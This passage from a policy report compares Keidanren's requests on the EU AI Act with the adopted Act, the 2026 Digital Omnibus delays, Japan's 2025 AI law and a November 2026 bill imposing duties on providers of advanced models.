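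Keidanren's objection was serious because none of the specific exceptions fits a check under the AI Act, but the word "clearly" was too strong. The EU would probably have to rely on the general exceptions and show that access was necessary. The adopted conditions make this easier, because the authority will already have tried other methods. Japan had also already accepted this kind of access in its 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States, which expressly lets regulators demand source code for a specific investigation, with safeguards against disclosure.

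### Fines

Keidanren worried that very high fines for a wide range of offences would make companies too cautious in Europe. It asked that penalties reflect the type of offence, the benefit gained and any malicious intent.

Both the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) and the adopted Act set each maximum as a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the percentage always gives the higher figure:

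| Offence | Maximum under the proposal | Maximum under the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 6%, or €600 million | 7%, or €700 million |
| Breach of the data requirements for high-risk systems | 6%, or €600 million | 3%, or €300 million |
| Breach of most other duties | 4%, or €400 million | 3%, or €300 million |
| Incorrect information to authorities | 2%, or €200 million | 1%, or €100 million |

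The maximum fine rose only for prohibited practices. It fell most for poor data, for which the proposal had set the same maximum as for prohibited practices. Under the adopted Act, authorities must also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and what it gained financially. The proposal's list of factors included neither, so Keidanren got much of what it had asked for.

The 2026 amendment did not change these percentages, but it lets the Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain systems directly, impose daily penalties on companies that ignore its orders. These penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for the same company.

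High maximum fines have a purpose even if authorities rarely impose them. The fixed sum for prohibited practices, €35 million, is only 0.35% of this company's turnover. If that were the limit, a large company might earn more from a banned practice than it would pay in fines.

### Keidanren's priorities and influence

In October 2021, Yamada selected five points from the opinion to present to the Japanese ministry's panel: the ban on live biometric identification by police, the breadth of the prohibited and high-risk classes, guidance on managing risk, relief for providers, and penalties. The five points did not include source code or the law's reach beyond the EU. Keidanren therefore seems to have worried more about what the law would require than about its application to Japanese companies. However, a short presentation could not cover every priority, and the slides on the 2020 comments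 did repeat the request to hear companies from outside the EU.

Keidanren's point about the police was mainly a request to clarify whether the ban would apply when police guard their own premises, or when a private company's AI detects something suspicious and the company reports it. The adopted Act resolves most of this. Its ban covers places open to an indefinite number of people, and the preamble excludes workplaces meant only for staff. The Act defines law enforcement as activities by the police or on their behalf, so a shop that reports a suspected thief on its own initiative is probably outside the ban.

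The final law resembles Keidanren's requests on data, source code and fines, but this does not show that Keidanren influenced it. Keidanren's opinion was one of about 300 responses, and European business groups had made similar requests. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already added "to the best extent possible" to its version of the data rule in December 2022, and could have taken the idea from any of these groups or from its own officials.

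Keidanren made two requests that few others had reason to make, so they are a better test of its influence. It asked the EU to clarify the law's consistency with the Japan-EU trade agreement and to create a route to certification for companies from outside the EU. The adopted Act does neither.

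## After the Act's adoption: reach, interoperability and Japan's own law

Since 2021, Keidanren's known statements on AI have mostly concerned Japan. A brief search found no Keidanren comments on the adopted AI Act, its guidelines or the Digital Omnibus (the EU's 2026 amendment). It also found none on AI laws in the United States or South Korea, though a fuller search might find comments on any of these. The EU has since postponed part of its law, and the Japanese government has begun to prepare binding rules.

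### Keidanren's agenda after 2021

Keidanren published a second AI strategy in October 2023, which aimed to promote active use of AI, respond to the risks of using it, and strengthen the capacity to develop AI in Japan. In its December 2024 long-term vision, *FUTURE DESIGN 2040*, Keidanren called for an "AI-Powered" society in which every field would benefit from human-centred AI.

Keidanren listed these positions in slides for a working group of the government's regulatory reform council in January 2026. It argued that Japan needs new technology to make up for its shrinking workforce, and that regulation must not hold back innovation. It then asked the government to allow AI services that rewrite a contract to suit the background of a particular deal. The Justice Ministry had warned in 2023 that such services could be ruled out by Japan's Attorney Act, which bars anyone but lawyers from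 doing legal work for pay.

Keidanren's main evidence was one corporate group, whose 20 legal staff spend 8,000 hours a year reviewing 4,000 contracts. Keidanren expected AI to save at least half of that time. It then extended the estimate to about 50,000 legal staff across Japan. Keidanren itself called the result "bold", and the forecast for one group is a poor guide to thousands of others.

In return, Keidanren suggested that the law could oblige companies to set up proper arrangements for judging the AI's output, or require lawyers to supervise the development of these services. It had been much less willing to accept new legal duties in its 2020 comments to Brussels. It may have been more willing here because these duties would open up a use of AI that the law now blocks.

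Keidanren's ideal is that AI corrects the document and a member of the legal department makes the final check. But it also expects the benefit to be relatively large for companies with little access to lawyers, and it counts about 3.99 million companies without a legal department. Few of them could check the result properly, so their protection would depend mostly on how well lawyers had supervised the service's development.

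EU law was a small part of Keidanren's plans. Its *2025年度 政策委員会等活動計画* (2025), a programme of committee work for the year, lists the EU's digital strategy as one of several topics for the Europe committee, along with climate policy and economic security. It does not mention the AI Act. The digital economy committee planned to work on sharing industrial data and on Japan's review of its personal data law.

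### How EU law reaches Japanese companies

Keidanren's research institute, the 21st Century Public Policy Institute, paid more attention to Europe. In April 2025 it published *EU法と日本企業* ("EU law and Japanese companies"), a study of how companies can respond to the extraterritorial application of EU law and the Brussels effect. In *EU規制の最新動向*, Suami, Minato and Funahashi (2026), three lawyers from the Tokyo firm Atsumi & Sakai, cite the study as evidence that Japanese companies had been following EU rules closely. They distinguish three ways EU law affects companies outside the EU.

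Extraterritorial application means that EU law itself imposes duties on a foreign company. The AI Act, for example, imposes duties on an Osaka firm that ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon.

The other two are forms of the Brussels effect. In the first, companies follow EU rules even where no law requires it, because they value access to the EU market. If the Osaka firm also sells its software to employers in Japan, it might document and test the Japanese version to EU standards as well, to avoid running two processes. In the second, governments outside the EU adopt similar laws, partly because companies that already follow EU rules press them to do so. Suami and colleagues cite Japan's personal data law, which parliament amended to fit the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The closest Japanese example in AI is the bill of November 2026, though the resemblance is limited.

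Suami and colleagues attribute the EU's influence to the size of its market, the Commission's capacity to enforce rules, and the strictness of those rules compared with other countries'. Companies also cannot avoid the rules by moving production, since the rules depend on where they sell.

Voluntary compliance may be less consistent for AI than this suggests. Software is easier to vary by country than a factory's production line, so a company can leave a feature out of its European version and keep it elsewhere. The AI Act's duty to consider where a high-risk system will be used, which Keidanren opposed, may also lead providers to train separate versions. Companies probably apply the Act's documentation and risk management requirements outside Europe more readily, because they can use much the same procedures for every version.

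### The Digital Omnibus

In 2025 the EU began to loosen some of its rules. Suami and colleagues trace this to the September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi blamed Europe's slow growth on its failure to keep up in digital technology, and criticised inconsistent and restrictive regulation. The Commission responded with a series of amending laws, and on 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, part of which concerned the AI Act.

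The adopted amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay mainly addresses the complaint that companies could not prepare in time because the technical standards showing them how to comply were late. Keidanren had made a related complaint in 2020, that it was unclear how to prove compliance. The Commission first proposed starting the countdown to the duties only once it had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. That would have dealt with the problem more directly, but companies would not have known the starting date in advance. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which let companies plan, but the duties could still apply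 before the standards are finished.

The delay also disadvantages the people the Act is meant to protect. If the Osaka firm's software ranks an applicant unfairly in early 2027, existing discrimination and data protection law will still protect that applicant, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not yet apply.

Other parts of the Commission's proposal also addressed business complaints. The Commission wanted to combine the AI Act's conformity assessment with the one already required by product safety law, so that manufacturers would not have to prove similar things twice. It also planned an EU-level regulatory sandbox from 2028, a kind of supervised testing that Keidanren had asked for in 2020. It proposed extending some reliefs for small firms, such as simpler documentation, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets, though few of Keidanren's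 large members would benefit from this directly.

Suami and colleagues warn Japanese companies not to mistake "simplification" for deregulation. Some of the changes reduce duties, while others clarify them, remove overlaps or postpone them. For instance, a single EU portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents should reduce paperwork, but companies might need better internal systems to gather the required information. Suami and colleagues also think that Japanese companies' interest in EU regulation fell sharply in 2025, as American tariffs became more urgent and the EU promised relief. If so, some companies may have stopped preparing for duties that the EU has only delayed.

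### Japan's 2025 law

Japan's parliament passed the country's first general AI law on 28 May 2025, and the law took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office said in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) that the law was introduced because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were uneasy about the technology. The law created a strategy headquarters of all government ministers, led by the prime minister, and provided for a national AI plan. It also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give companies guidance.

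Japan's law requires companies to cooperate with government policy, but sets no penalty if they do not. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in *日本の AI 法制*, a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, finds that only one of the law's 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies. The firm still advises companies not to ignore the subject, because in practice the government's guidelines set out how they should behave. The law gave Japan's soft-law approach a statutory basis without changing it much.

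The law's main weakness soon became clear when the government used it to investigate how companies develop and use AI, and some did not cooperate. A government working group recorded this in November 2026 without naming the companies, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. This is a more basic problem than the weak incentives that METI's expert group worried about in 2021, because a government that cannot get information from companies has difficulty judging whether guidelines are working.

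### The bill of November 2026

The Cabinet Office's working group first met on 28 October 2026. Two weeks later, officials presented a first draft with safety duties, reports to the government and orders backed by penalties, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). On 27 November, a government panel outlined a bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government wanted to finish it soon and send it to parliament. According to a Kyodo report that IT之家 carried in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the government meant to address AI that behaves in unintended ways.

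The working group had set out the reasoning on 18 November. It still considered it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, or to cover all AI risks in one law. It wanted to leave most problems to existing laws and guidelines, and to add duties only where AI could cause serious disruption to society, for example through cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, or unexpected behaviour by the AI itself.

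The rules would cover a provider if its AI was capable enough to play a central part in such harm and people in Japan used it to a certain extent. Nihon Jiji Shimbun quotes the group as saying that the rules should "naturally" cover foreign services that meet these conditions. Jiji thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

Japan would therefore apply its own law extraterritorially, as the EU does. But the test of use in Japan is meant to let providers recognise that they have duties, and it avoids much of the uncertainty in the AI Act's output rule. However, the group has not said how much use would trigger those duties.

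The Osaka firm's hiring software shows how much narrower the bill is than the AI Act. In the EU, the software is high-risk because it can affect people's careers, even if it is technically simple. In Japan, it would probably fall outside the new rules, since the group was considering an exemption for specialised services that pose little risk by design. An applicant who suspected discrimination would then have to rely on existing law.

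Companies that build services on someone else's AI would also have lighter obligations, if any. The group thought the original provider should take the safety measures, and was wary of placing the same duties on companies that use a model already covered by the law. This would suit the many Keidanren members that buy AI rather than develop it. It makes sense for dangers from the model itself, such as help with making a weapon. It works less well if the company building the service removes the model's safeguards or connects the model to sensitive equipment.

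The penalties also differ from the EU's. Under the AI Act, an authority can fine a company for breaking a duty. The Japanese working group preferred "indirect" penalties, which apply to companies that fail to report or that defy the government. If a provider neglected its safety measures, the government could recommend improvements, then order them, and punish the provider only if it still did not comply.

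This approach gives companies a chance to correct mistakes and avoids punishing them under rules whose technical details are still unclear. It is less suited to sudden disasters, because a provider that carelessly released a dangerous model could cause serious harm before the government had ordered anything, and the new penalties would not apply to that carelessness.

The working group had not set any amounts by 18 November, and Jiji's report on the bill gave none. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, gives maximum penalties of ¥100 million (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals. These figures need to be checked against the bill. A fine of that size would mean little to a leading AI company, so the prison term and the publicity would probably matter more.

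The bill is at most a weak example of the Brussels effect. The working group cited EU law as a reason to act, but it also cited California's law and growing worries about misuse. It rejected a general law on AI risks, the most distinctive feature of the EU's approach. Japan would mainly share with Europe the view that providers of the most capable models should have binding duties.

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions. It did not hear from Keidanren that day, and a news search found no Keidanren statement on the bill. The group's outline nevertheless resembles what Keidanren asked of Brussels in 2020, which was to keep the rules narrow and take care with trade secrets.

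### Interoperability in practice

A company that provides an advanced model worldwide could soon have legal duties in Europe, Japan and several American states. The working group wanted to align Japan's rules with those abroad to limit this burden. Officials had given it a table comparing foreign laws, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises. The EU part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and have their own rules in the adopted Act.

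| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" from 10^25 training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California and other US states | From 10^26 training operations | $1 million |
| Japan, 18 November outline | Highly capable models used in Japan; no figure yet | Not yet set |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but below the American one. Japan could choose either figure, or define capability by testing what a model can do. Tests would measure the danger more directly, but their results come later and depend on how well the testers work. A provider can count operations before training ends. A different Japanese criterion would not necessarily add much work if companies could reuse the same evidence to meet it.

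That would require shared standards. If Japan and the EU accepted the same method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a provider could run the test once and send both authorities the results. Each government could still decide for itself how much risk to accept. Without a common method, even identically worded laws could require two sets of tests.

Governments could also recognise each other's assessments, as Keidanren asked in 2020. This would help makers of products that need an outside assessment, such as some medical devices. It would do little for the Osaka firm, because providers of hiring software assess their own systems under the AI Act. Recognition also requires each side to trust the other's assessors. Japan's bill would create no equivalent check for most of the uses on the EU's high-risk list.

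Common reporting may be the easiest place to start. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that one model evaluation and one report should be valid in several countries. It also wanted reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme that Japan launched in 2023, to count towards any legal duty to report. Google asked Japan to align incident reporting with its existing system for cybersecurity incidents, and to require reports only for cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan.

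Google's narrower version would save more paperwork, but authorities would not learn about near misses, and that information could help them prevent future incidents. Anthropic's proposal keeps more of the information and removes the duplication, but governments would still have to agree on what a report contains, how soon a company must send it and who may see the trade secrets in it.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer in the SoftBank group, feared that rules that didn't reach foreign providers would leave Japanese companies with most of the burden. The working group's plan to cover foreign services would address this if the rules could be enforced. But a fine or an order may be hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in Japan, so the government would probably need help from authorities abroad.

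Business groups from both regions also want closer cooperation. The EU-Japan Business Round Table (2025) sends joint recommendations to the leaders of the EU and Japan. The European Business Council in Japan and the Japan Business Council in Europe lead its working party on trade and regulation. Executives from the software company Dassault Systèmes and from Fujitsu led the working party on digital matters, according to the Round Table's *日・EU 両政府への提言* (2025). The Round Table is separate from Keidanren, so its recommendations are not statements of Keidanren's position.

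In April 2026, the trade working party proposed an EU-Japan "competitiveness alliance" in the Round Table's *日・EU 両政府への提言* (2026). It wanted the two sides to develop and apply common criteria other than price to make markets fair. For AI, such criteria could include safety or security, and a supplier that met them once could use the same evidence in both markets. But the EU and Japan would first have to agree on which AI systems need to meet them, and the AI Act and the Japanese bill differ greatly on this.
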